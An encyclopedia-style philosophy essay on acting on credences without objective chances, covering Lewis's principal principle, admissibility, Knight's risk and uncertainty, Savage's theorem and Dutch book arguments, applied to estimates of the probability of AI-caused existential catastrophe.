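# Acting on credences where there are no objective chances: expected utility, the principal principle and estimates of AI catastrophe

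## Credence, chance and the problem of the one-off catastrophe

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will bring about. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account, she should weight the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and choose the act with the highest total. For many decisions, people can estimate these probabilities from records, as when an insurer uses decades of data on house fires. No such records exist for an existential catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Expert estimates of its probability range from far below 1% to above 50%, and none is based on repeated trials. Whether these estimates can rationally guide a decision depends first on what kind of probability they are.

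### Credence and chance

When someone is about to toss a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half, and it is natural to take that number as a fact about the coin, the tosser and the surrounding air. Probability can also describe what a person knows. If a reader has not looked up the millionth decimal digit of pi, it seems right for her to give a probability of one in ten that it is a 7, since there are ten digits and she has no reason to favour any of them. The digit could never have been different, and a computer can find it in moments, so the one in ten describes her information rather than a fact about pi.

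A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. A chance is a probability that exists in the world independently of anyone's opinion. The reader's one-tenth is a credence with no matching chance (if the proposition about pi has a chance at all, it is 0 or 1). The coin's one half is a chance, and would be one even if everybody believed the coin was loaded. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis argued that science needs both concepts and that neither can replace the other. His standard example of chance was the decay of a tritium atom within a year. He also took coin tossing to be a chance process, but offered radioactive decay as a substitute for readers who doubted that we could set up a toss and be sure its chance of heads was exactly 50%.

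Lewis also separated chance from frequency. A fair coin may land heads 56 times in a hundred tosses even though its chance of heads was one half on each toss, and an atom has a chance of decaying whether or not any similar atom exists. So a one-off event may still have an objective chance, although there may be no way to measure it.

Chances also change with time. Lewis imagined someone who walks through a labyrinth and tosses a coin at each fork to choose her turn. When she enters at 11:00, she has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30, after some bad turns, the chance has fallen to 26%. It rises to 78% by 11:45, and once she reaches the centre it stays at 100%. If AI catastrophe has a chance, that chance may also change as people build AI systems and add safeguards.

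Credence and chance are easy to confuse because they often have the same value. Someone who is sure a coin is fair, and has no inside information about how it will land, should have a credence of one half that it will land heads. Lewis's principal principle generalizes this rule. Credence and chance are harder to keep apart with AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That figure is his credence, though he may also mean it as an estimate of a chance. Axios added that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, in which case it is not a precise credence.

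### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number for how good the outcome is. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure the agent's preferences, which need not be selfish: she may care about strangers or future generations as much as about herself. The expected utility of an act a is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each multiplied by its probability given that act:

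EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She may end up dry and unencumbered (utility 10), dry but carrying an umbrella (5), or wet (0). The probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

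The advice depends on how far apart the utilities are, as well as on how she ranks the outcomes. If the same outcomes have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The advice also depends on the probability of rain. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is better only if that probability is above one half, so a walker who cannot say whether it is 40% or 60% does not know what to do, even if she knows exactly how much she hates getting wet.

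The formula also requires the probability of each outcome *given the act*. The informal term p(doom) means a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. This single figure is not enough to decide whether to take a precaution, because that decision requires one probability of catastrophe with the precaution and another without it. Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether the precaution would make any difference.

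The mathematics of expected utility does not specify what the probability P stands for. Many theorists read it as the agent's own credence, which gives subjective expected utility. Others read it as objective chance, or as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The choice hardly matters when deciding whether to take an umbrella, because a good forecast will bring the three probabilities close together. For an AI catastrophe they may differ widely, and the objective chance may not exist.

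The usual appeal to the long run does not help much here either. A gambler who repeats the same independent bet many times will very probably average close to its expected value per bet, so a casino has good reason to care about expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and under different conditions each time, so it is unclear why facts about repeated gambles should bear on those choices. Extinction is an even harder case because there would be no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

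### Risk and uncertainty

Economists' vocabulary for decisions without statistics goes back to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past experience, and "uncertainty" when a situation is so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group.

Anyone can work out the probability of rolling a six without throwing the die. A fire insurer cannot say which building will burn, but it can count how many buildings of that type have burned. Knight contrasted both cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can calculate an estimate, but there are too few cases like his for anyone to tabulate how often such estimates are wrong. It is at least as hard to compile such statistics for a catastrophe from a technology that does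 not yet exist in its dangerous form.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight called it "fatally misleading" to speak of the objective probability that a judgment is correct, but he insisted just as firmly that people do estimate how likely their judgments are to be correct. They also estimate how far to trust that first estimate, and what they do depends on both. Where only a single instance is at issue, Knight saw no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. He qualified this because an intelligent person rarely treats a decision as wholly isolated from the others in her life, but he made an exception for decisions with one's whole fortune or one's life at stake. An existential catastrophe looks like the largest possible case of that exception, so calling it "uncertain" in Knight's sense does not by itself show that nobody should act on an estimate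 of it.

His example of an urn shows that there are intermediate states between ignorance and knowledge of the odds. One man knows only that the urn contains red and black balls, and if he has to bet he must treat the colours as equally likely. Another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. A third, who may look into a large urn but not count the balls, can estimate the proportion, which is better than knowing nothing about it but less reliable than a count. Much of the dispute about AI forecasts is over whether the forecasters have even this kind of partial evidence.

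Knight's distinction concerns whether people can measure a probability, while Lewis's concerns whether there is an objective chance to measure. An atom of an isotope that no one has studied has a chance of decaying this year, although no one can say what that chance is. An AI catastrophe is uncertain in Knight's sense whether or not it has an objective chance.

### Where the probabilities come from

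Modern expected utility theory rests on two theorems that treat probability in opposite ways. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, published in 1944, takes the probabilities in lotteries as given and derives utilities from a person's preferences among those lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how strong these preferences are by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varying the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

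Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets four conditions exactly when some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). If two lotteries share a component, that component does not affect which she prefers (independence). The fourth condition, continuity, bears most directly on catastrophe. It requires that, however bad an outcome is, she would accept some sufficiently small probability of it for a modest gain. People accept such a gamble when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, since crossing carries a small risk of death, though many reject the condition when they first hear it.

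That result is about lotteries with known odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has no such odds, and even with good weather statistics for the region, she must judge whether they apply to that day.

Leonard Savage dealt with her situation in 1954 by deriving the probabilities as well. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the states are not given probabilities in advance. A person's preferences between bets reveal her beliefs. If she would rather win a prize in the event of a dry summer than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she considers a dry summer more probable than heads. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) sets out a version of Savage's theorem that turns such comparisons into numbers using a family of standard events with known measures,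 which one can picture as a raffle with as many tickets as necessary. If she is indifferent between staking the prize on 30 tickets out of 100 and staking it on a dry summer, her credence in a dry summer is 0.3. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and together with a utility function it represents her as maximising expected utility.

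The theorem does not require that a dry summer have a chance of 0.3, or any chance, which makes it attractive for one-off events. Its drawback is that the axioms rule out inconsistent preferences but put almost no limit on what a person believes, so someone with a p(doom) of 0.001 and someone with one of 0.6 can both satisfy every axiom.

Extinction raises a further difficulty for inferring credences from betting preferences. Savage assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on an objection by Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes, asks whether any act could bring total bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Savage also required that a prize be worth the same in every state. Nobody can spend a prize that pays out on human extinction, so a person's reluctance to take that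 bet reveals very little about how probable she thinks extinction is. A defender of credences about extinction therefore has reason to treat them as more than a summary of betting preferences, as states of mind in their own right.

### Three questions, four positions

Arguments about p(doom) often fail to distinguish whether a rational person may have a credence where there is no chance from whether she may *act* on it. The example of the digit of pi suggests that she may have such a credence. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* requires any account of chance to explain the authority of chances over both belief and choice. Someone could accept that a credence is reasonable without a corresponding chance and still deny that it has the authority over choice that a known chance would have.

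It is also unclear whether a government may act on such a credence. A minister decides for people whose credences differ from hers, and she can compel them to go along. She may be entitled to risk her own savings on a hunch without being entitled to risk theirs.

There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that a rational agent should maximise expected utility by her own credences, whether or not they correspond to any objective chances. The second is that the right act is the one with the best prospects according to the objective chances, and that credences matter to the extent that they track those chances. The third, held by defenders of imprecise credence, is that when the evidence does not single out one number, a rational person's state of belief is a set of probability functions, and she should consider the whole set when choosing. The fourth, which concerns public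 decisions, is that a government should not let estimates of catastrophe guide policy unless they rest on grounds that the people bound by the policy could be expected to accept, such as a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory.

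## What the principal principle says, and where it is silent

Lewis arrived at the principal principle through a questionnaire about a coin to be tossed at noon. Suppose a person is sure that the coin is fair, but has a good deal of evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's centre of mass is out of place, it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. If she is still sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50%, Lewis thought her credence in heads should also be 50%. She may well be stubborn to remain so sure, but the earlier tosses are relevant to this one only as evidence about its chance of landing heads, and she has already made up her mind about that.

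That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. She is still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but her credence in heads should now be close to 100%. To cover both cases, Lewis needed a rule that ties credence to chance except when someone has news of the outcome itself.

### The formula

The rule concerns a proposition X, a time t, a number x from 0 to 1, and a body of evidence E:

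P₀(X | Ch_t(X) = x and E) = x

Under the principal principle, a rational person's credence in X, conditional on evidence E and on the chance of X at time t being x, should be x. E must be consistent with that chance and admissible at t, though admissibility is hard to define.

P₀ is the agent's initial credence function, the credences she would have before receiving any evidence. Pettigrew's *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) uses Lewis's word "superbaby" for someone in that state. Lewis started with initial credences because a person's present credences may already reflect news of the outcome. The agent gets her present credences by conditionalizing, so her credence in X today is P₀(X | everything she has learned).

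Lewis required P₀ to obey the probability axioms and to give zero credence only to what is impossible, since no evidence could raise a credence that started at zero. He also required it to be reasonable, but offered no analysis of reasonableness. He thought we distinguish reasonable from unreasonable responses to evidence, even if we cannot say what the difference is.

The time matters because chances change, as they did for the walker in Lewis's labyrinth. Someone who knows the walker's chances of success at both 11:00 and 11:30 should go by the later figure. If she applies the formula to the chance at 11:00, news of the walker's bad turns is inadmissible, because it contains information that the earlier chance could not reflect.

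The letter x stands for a particular number, such as 0.5. Lewis warned against replacing it with "the chance of X, whatever that is". Under that reading, anyone who believed a fair coin was loaded would be irrational just for being wrong about the coin. The principle concerns what a person should believe *given* a hypothesis about the chance. So if AI catastrophe has an objective chance, a forecaster whose credence is far from it has not necessarily broken the principle.

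### Which evidence is admissible

Lewis counted evidence as admissible when it affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about the outcome's chance. Facts about the past are usually admissible, and so are facts about how chances depend on the past. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, gives the example of predicting tomorrow's weather. The fact that it has rained for three days is admissible, but the fact that everyone will be carrying umbrellas tomorrow is not.

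Bradley also describes a case where the test seems to go wrong. A patient's chance of surviving an operation is 95%, but it is only 50% conditional on her being disposed to an allergic reaction to one of the drugs. The information that she has this disposition looks admissible by Lewis's test, because she acquired the disposition in the past and the information affects her credence in survival by changing what she thinks about her chances. But if it is admissible, the formula gives her a credence of 0.95 in survival given the disposition, when it should plainly be 0.5.

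A defender of Lewis could question Bradley's numbers. On Lewis's view, whatever has already happened has a chance of 1. If the patient already has the disposition, her present chance of survival is therefore 50%, and the 95% is a figure for patients in general. Both numbers can belong to one set of chances only if the disposition is still a matter of chance, with a probability of at most 10%. This reply saves the formula but makes it harder to apply. Someone who reads 95% off a hospital's records cannot treat it as her own chance unless she knows that it takes account of everything relevant about her, and very often she does not know this.

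Bradley prefers a rule that avoids the question. Let ch be a complete assignment of chances, covering every proposition that has one. The rule, which Bradley calls Credence from Chance, is:

P(X | Ch = ch) = ch(X)

It follows that her credence in X, given ch and further evidence E, should be ch(X | E), the chance of X conditional on E. In the surgery case that is 0.5, and we don't need to decide whether the allergy is admissible. Bradley restricts the rule to people who are never certain of something while thinking that its present chance may be below 1, which excludes cases involving crystal balls and oracles. We could still call E admissible for X exactly when ch(X | E) = ch(X), meaning that E makes no difference to the chance of X, but Bradley concludes that this notion is not very interesting.

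*Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* observes that attempts to define admissibility more directly have not produced a consensus. Ismael points out in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* (2008) that defining inadmissible evidence as evidence that overrides the chances makes the principle empty, since it would then only require people to match their credences to the chances when they have no reason to do otherwise. Ismael's alternative is that information can override the chances only if nobody could derive it from events in their past using the dynamical laws and a standard statistical assumption about how the world began.

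Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, recommend dropping admissibility altogether. Part of their case is a short proof that evidence cannot be admissible for every proposition. If evidence E were, it would be admissible for E itself. A person's credence in E, given E and that the chance of E is 0.3, would then have to be 0.3, but the probability of anything given itself is 1. Evidence can therefore be admissible only relative to a particular proposition.

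Wroński and colleagues also show that admissible evidence is scarce in simple models if it has to be probabilistically independent of the outcome. With a fair six-sided die, learning that the result is odd leaves the probability of a 4 or a 5 at one third. With a fair five-sided die, no two events are independent in this way (leaving aside events that are certain or impossible), because five is a prime number. They prove that independent pairs of events become even rarer as a model with equally probable outcomes grows.

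### Chances that undermine themselves

Lewis's own account of chance caused another problem. He hoped to explain chances as a summary of the whole pattern of events in the world's history, including the future. On such an account, a theory of chance can assign some chance to a future that would make the theory false.

A simplified version of the view shows the difficulty. Suppose a world's entire history is ten tosses of one coin, and the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads. If five land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2, and ten heads in a row had a chance of 1/1024. But if all ten had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. So given that the chance is 1/2, ten heads is impossible and a rational person's credence in it should be 0, while the principal principle requires 1/1024.

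In 1994 Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis proposed a correction, the New Principle. *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* states it using two propositions: H, a complete history of the world up to a time, and T, the complete theory of how chances depend on history. A person's credence in X given H and T should equal the chance of X *given T*:

P₀(X | H and T) = Ch(X | T)

In the toy world, the chance of ten heads given that the theory is true is 0, so the contradiction disappears. The New Principle has problems, since it appears to require a chance for the theory of chance itself, as *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance* (2022) argues. But it changes only which chance a credence should match, so, like the original principle, it doesn't apply to a proposition that has no objective chance.

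### When the chance is unknown

People seldom know a chance exactly. Suppose a person is sure that X has a chance and divides her credence among several hypotheses about it: that it is x₁, that it is x₂, and so on. By the law of total probability, her credence in X is the sum, over these hypotheses, of her credence in each one multiplied by her credence in X given that hypothesis. The principal principle sets her credence in X given each hypothesis equal to the chance named in it. So, provided she has no inadmissible evidence:

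P(X) = Σ P(Ch(X) = xᵢ) × xᵢ

Someone who is unsure of the chance should set her credence to the average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she finds each of them. In the last item of Lewis's questionnaire, she has credence 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 62%, although she doesn't think the chance could be 62%. When she also has evidence E that may be inadmissible, Pettigrew averages the possible values of the chance of X *conditional on E*. She doesn't have to know that conditional chance, as long as she has opinions about what it might be.

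Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.9, and is the same on every toss. A person who thinks the two values equally likely has a credence of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 that the first toss will land heads.

Suppose the first toss lands heads. That result is three times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.9 as it is if the chance is 0.3, so she should now have credence 0.75 that the chance is 0.9 and 0.25 that it is 0.3. Her credence in heads on the second toss is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.75. If the first toss had landed tails, her credence in heads on the second would have fallen to 0.375.

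Someone who *knows* that the chance of heads is 0.6 also begins with a credence of 0.6, but she keeps it however the first toss lands. Lewis called such a credence resilient, a term he borrowed from Brian Skyrms. The two people would bet alike on the first toss but differently on the second. A p(doom) of 10% is ambiguous in the same way. It might reflect confidence that the chance is 10%, or it might be the average of 1% and 19%, in which case one piece of news could change it a lot.

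The formula does not determine the weights. Two people may agree that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.9 and still disagree about which is more likely. If one gives 0.9 a weight of 10% and the other gives it 90%, their credences in heads are 0.36 and 0.84, and both obey the principle. Pettigrew accepts this and sees no problem in it for a Bayesian who does not expect evidence to single out one rational response. It is more of a problem for anyone who hoped the principle would settle a disagreement between forecasters.

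### When there may be no chance

The averaging formula assumed that X has a chance. Lewis defined credence on all propositions, but he assumed only that a broad class of them have chances. He had no definite reason to think that any proposition lacks a chance, and said that only caution kept him from assuming they all have one. Bradley's framework allows for propositions without chances. It assigns chances to the propositions in a set Ω*, while beliefs range over a set Ω that contains everything in Ω* and may contain more.

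Let D be the proposition that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that D has a chance of 0.1, and credence 0.4 that D has no chance. Write q for her credence in D given that it has no chance. Then:

P(D) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × q = 0.06 + 0.4q

The principal principle fixes the 0.06 but does not constrain q, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so her overall credence in D can be anything from 0.06 to 0.46. Her p(doom) is 8% if q is 0.05 and 26% if q is 0.5, even though her views about the chances are the same in both cases. The width of the range, 0.4, is her credence that D has no objective chance. If she were certain that it had none, the range would run from 0 to 1.

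Some values of q are still unreasonable. Her credences have to be consistent with each other, so if she gives only 20% to anyone ever building an AI system capable of causing such a catastrophe, she cannot give 30% to the catastrophe. She also has to respond sensibly to her evidence. But these requirements come from the probability axioms and general standards of evidence, not from Lewis's principle.

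When people say that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, they may mean that an objective chance exists but is unknown, or that no objective chance exists. If one exists, then under the principal principle a person's credence must lie between the lowest and highest chances she thinks possible, and research into the chance could narrow that range. If none exists, research may still give her good reasons to change her credence, but it cannot do so by discovering the chance.

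### What does not follow

A critic of p(doom) estimates might argue that since AI catastrophe has no objective chance, nobody can have a rational credence in it. Whether it has a chance is a separate question, but even if it has none, the conclusion does not follow from the principal principle. The principle states what credence to have given that the chance is x. When there is no x, it has no application, and a rule that does not apply to a case cannot forbid anything in it. (A speed limit for motorways is not a ban on driving elsewhere.)

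The argument would also make the principle almost useless. The weights in Lewis's averaging formula, such as the 27%, 22% and 51% in his questionnaire, are credences in propositions about what the chance is. Bradley declines to assume that such propositions have chances. If they do not, and every credence without a chance is irrational, then the weights are irrational and nobody can apply the formula to an unknown chance.

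Lewis showed how to form a credence when the chance is unknown, but defenders of the estimates cannot use this to justify a forecaster's p(doom) of 10%. The principle is equally compatible with 2% and with 60%, given other weights or another value of q, so her reasons for 10% have to come from what she knows about AI. If she calls her 10% an estimate of the chance, she also assumes that there is one, and the principle does not support that assumption either.

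The principle does rule out some combinations of belief. Someone who is certain that the chance of catastrophe lies between 1% and 5%, and who has no inadmissible evidence, cannot rationally have a p(doom) of 30%. We can therefore use the principle to find an inconsistency in a forecaster's beliefs only if she has said what she thinks about the chance, as well as giving her p(doom).

### Does the principle imply indifference?

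Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, tried to show that anyone who accepts Lewis's principle must also accept a far more controversial one. The principle of indifference requires a person with no evidence to divide her credence equally among the possibilities. Many Bayesians accept the link between credence and chance but otherwise let people start from any coherent credences they like. If the argument works, they can't consistently hold this position, because anyone who accepts the principal principle must have a credence of one half in certain propositions on which she has no relevant evidence.

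Their example involves two tests, an a-test and an f-test, each of which comes out positive or negative. A person knows that the chance of a positive a-test is 0.8. She knows nothing about the f-test and nothing that links the two. Let A be the proposition that the a-test is positive, and F the proposition that the f-test is positive. The argument has three premises:

1. By the principal principle, her credence in A should be 0.8.
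2. If she learned that F is true, her credence in A should still be 0.8, because she has no evidence that F is relevant to A. Hawthorne and colleagues call the general rule behind this Condition 1.
3. If she learned only that A is true if and only if F is true, so that the two results match, her credence in A should again be 0.8, because she has no evidence about F. The rule behind this is Condition 2.

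If f is her credence in F, then her credence in A given F is her credence that both tests are positive, divided by f. Her credence in A given a match is her credence that both are positive, divided by her credence in a match. Both of these conditional credences are 0.8, so f must equal her credence in a match. The tests match if both are positive or both are negative, and since Condition 1 makes them independent, her credence in a match is 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f). Setting this equal to f gives f = 0.5. Any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8 would give the same answer.

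The critics concentrate on Condition 2. In *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, Gallow credits Titelbaum and Hart, along with Pettigrew, with finding the flaw. Titelbaum and Hart argue that the condition rests on a mistaken intuition about what people learn from "if and only if". If the person had begun with a credence of 0.3 in F, her credence that both tests are positive would be 0.24, and that both are negative 0.14. On learning that the results match, she should lower her credence in A from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Had she begun with 0.8 in F, her credence in A would rise to about 0.94. Learning that the results match leaves her credence in A unchanged only if her credence in F is one half. Given Condition 1, Condition 2 therefore amounts to the conclusion that Hawthorne and colleagues wanted to prove.

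Hawthorne and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three replies. First, the principle concerns initial credences, so no earlier opinion about F could affect the result. Second, whether evidence is admissible should depend on the proposition and not on who is considering it, because otherwise the principle reduces to the rule that credence should match chance unless it doesn't. Third, the person has no evidence about F, so favoring F over its negation would be arbitrary, and arbitrary preferences should not decide what counts as a defeater. The second reply has some force, but the third assumes that it is a fault to start with uneven credences when one has no evidence, which a subjective Bayesian denies.

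Pettigrew gives a precise definition of admissibility, drawing on work by Isaac Levi, and shows that Condition 2 fails under it. Evidence E is admissible for A if A and E are independent under every possible chance function. The definition agrees with Lewis's clear cases, since it admits facts about the past and excludes news of the outcome. Yet A and F can be independent under a chance function while the chance of A conditional on a match takes any value. Pettigrew's counterexample to indifference is the proposition that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. For someone with no evidence, its chance could be anything from 0 to 1. She may weight those possibilities however she likes and still obey the principal principle, so her credence need not be one half.

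Three of the four philosophers who made the argument have since replied that this definition makes the principle too easy to avoid. Suppose a windsurfer knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and when high tide will be tomorrow. The tide is a future event, and some conceivable chance function links it to the coin. Her knowledge of the tide is therefore inadmissible on Pettigrew's definition, so she could have a credence of 0.99 in heads without violating the principle. They think this credence is unreasonable by ordinary standards, and that the same standards support Conditions 1 and 2.

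The windsurfer is surely being unreasonable, but her mistake is the belief she needs to reach 0.99, that the chance of heads given that tide is very probably close to 1. Whether we say that she violates the principal principle or that she holds a silly opinion about chances is partly a choice of description. Either way, her case is no reason to think that a credence in F other than one half is irrational.

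Wroński and colleagues tested the claim with a case in which a person has credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in three possibilities. If either of the first two is true, the chances are 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second. If the third is true, its chance is 1. Given that the chances are 1/3 and 2/3, her credence in the first possibility is 1/7 divided by 3/7, or 1/3, as the principle requires, and her other credences match the chances in the same way. But no combination of sevenths adds up to one half, so she satisfies the principal principle without having a credence of 0.5 in anything. Wroński and colleagues concede that their case could instead be described as a counterexample to Condition 2. Even then, the indifference would come from Condition 2 and not from Lewis's principle. Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, had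 already derived the same result without using anything that resembles the principal principle. Gallow goes further and argues that the two principles contradict each other, so no Bayesian can hold both.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not make 50% the rational p(doom). Hawthorne and colleagues limit it to logically simple propositions about which a person has no relevant evidence. Their example is "Fido is exploding", said of a dog that nobody in the conversation has seen. The proposition is simple, but what people know about dogs in general, including how often they explode, is relevant evidence, so indifference does not apply. People also know something about AI systems, the companies that build them and how governments have handled dangerous technologies. That evidence may be thin and hard to interpret, but it is enough to put AI catastrophe outside the scope of the argument.

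## The case that credences are enough

A person may have to act even where there is no objective chance for her credence to match. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the twentieth century, all tied credences to choices. On the view that grew out of their work, a person should maximise expected utility using her own credences, and she needs no objective chances to do so.

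Suppose a minister must decide whether to make an AI company run a safety test that would delay its new system by a year. If she puts off the decision, the company will release the system untested, so waiting has the same result as refusing. She counts the delay as a loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 500, and is sure the test would prevent any catastrophe. If she maximises expected utility, she should refuse only if her credence in a catastrophe without the test is at most 1 in 500. She may say she has no opinion about the probability, but if she refuses, she acts as if she thinks it is very low.

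People who think that credences are enough hold that choices in general imply judgements about how likely or how harmful outcomes are. A family that builds a house on a flood plain treats a flood as unlikely, or as not very harmful, even if nobody in the family has thought about floods. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people maximise expected utility. A minister who chose by some other rule might refuse the test without thinking catastrophe improbable. Defenders therefore have to show that rational choices maximise expected utility, which they mainly try to do with Savage's theorem.

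### What Savage assumed and proved

Ramsey had already shown in 1926 how to work out a credence from choices. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, reconstructs the method with a best outcome b, a middling outcome m and a worst outcome w. Suppose a person is indifferent between having m for certain and a bet that gives her b if event E happens and w if it does not. If she maximises expected utility, then:

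u(m) = P(E) × u(b) + (1 − P(E)) × u(w)

P(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

If b, m and w have utilities of 100, 30 and 0, her credence in E is 0.3. Ramsey had a way of finding the utilities without already knowing her credences, so the calculation is not circular. But the calculation assumes that she maximises expected utility.

Savage derived this from simpler assumptions about her preferences among acts. She can rank any two acts, her rankings contain no cycles, and she cares about at least some differences between outcomes. If she would rather bet a dollar on rain than on snow, she would also rather bet two dollars on rain, since otherwise we could not tell from her bets which she thought more probable. And if she thinks X more probable than Z, she can divide the possibilities into parts so improbable that she would still think X more probable than Z together with any one part. Savage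 accepted this last assumption because she could imagine tossing a coin so many times that every particular sequence of heads and tails became very improbable. She need not think the coin is fair, so the assumption does not depend on known chances.

The most important assumption is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to happen, a person's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does happen. Suppose two home insurance policies have the same premium and differ only if her house burns down, in which case one pays for a flat nearby during the repairs and the other pays a lump sum. She prefers the lump sum. Both insurers then announce that they will refund the premium after any year without a fire. The refund improves both policies, but they still differ only if there is a fire, so she should still prefer the lump sum.

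The principle makes it possible to value an act by adding up what it contributes in each state of the world, because the contribution from one state does not depend on what happens in the others. Expected utility is a sum of this kind. But some people's preferences violate the principle. In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that one can set out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
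|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Some people prefer the certain million in option 1 to option 2, but prefer option 4 to option 3. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. The sure-thing principle therefore requires people to ignore those tickets, so a defender of Savage has to say that people with these preferences are making a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that the preferences are rationally permissible, and someone who agrees with her has no reason to accept Savage's conclusion that a rational person always maximises expected utility.

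Savage proved that these axioms give a person exactly one probability function, along with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds the result especially powerful as a guide to how people should choose: anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if she had a single definite belief, whatever she thinks about the nature of probability. A person who believes that AI catastrophe has no chance can accept every axiom, so she ought to act as if she had a definite credence in it. (Daniel Ellsberg objected in 1961 that even a fully rational person need not act on a single probability function, an objection that defenders of imprecise credence have taken up.)

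The credences are unique only if each outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if it stays dry. On Savage's reading, she has a credence of 0.5 in rain. But she would have the same preference if her credence in rain were 0.25 and money were worth three times as much to her on a wet day, when she needs taxis. Her choices reveal only the product of her credence and utility. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) discusses an argument by the economist Edi Karni that Savage's axioms are compatible with utilities that vary from state to state.

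Jeffrey's version of the theory avoids one of Savage's difficulties with extinction. Because it treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, it does not require an act that brings bliss to everybody even in a state where a meteor has killed them. However, Jeffrey's axioms do not single out one probability function.

### A sure loss and a worse score

Two other arguments try to show directly that credences should obey the probability axioms. A person might, for example, have a credence of 0.3 in an event and 0.8 in its negation.

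The Dutch book argument assumes that a person with credence p in a proposition regards p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. If her credences in an event and its negation are 0.3 and 0.8, she will pay 30 cents for a ticket on the event and 80 cents for a ticket on its negation. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.10 to get $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.6, a bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1. She is safe from both losses only if the two credences add up to 1. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes his condition, coherence, as both necessary and sufficient for being safe from every such set of bets. Credences are coherent if they fit some probability function.

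She could protect her money by refusing to bet, but she would still be valuing the same thing at two prices. The two tickets together pay exactly a dollar, and her prices for them add up to $1.10. She could reply that she never agreed to value a pair of tickets at the sum of their separate prices. That reply is weak when the stakes are a dollar, but more plausible when they are large enough to change her life.

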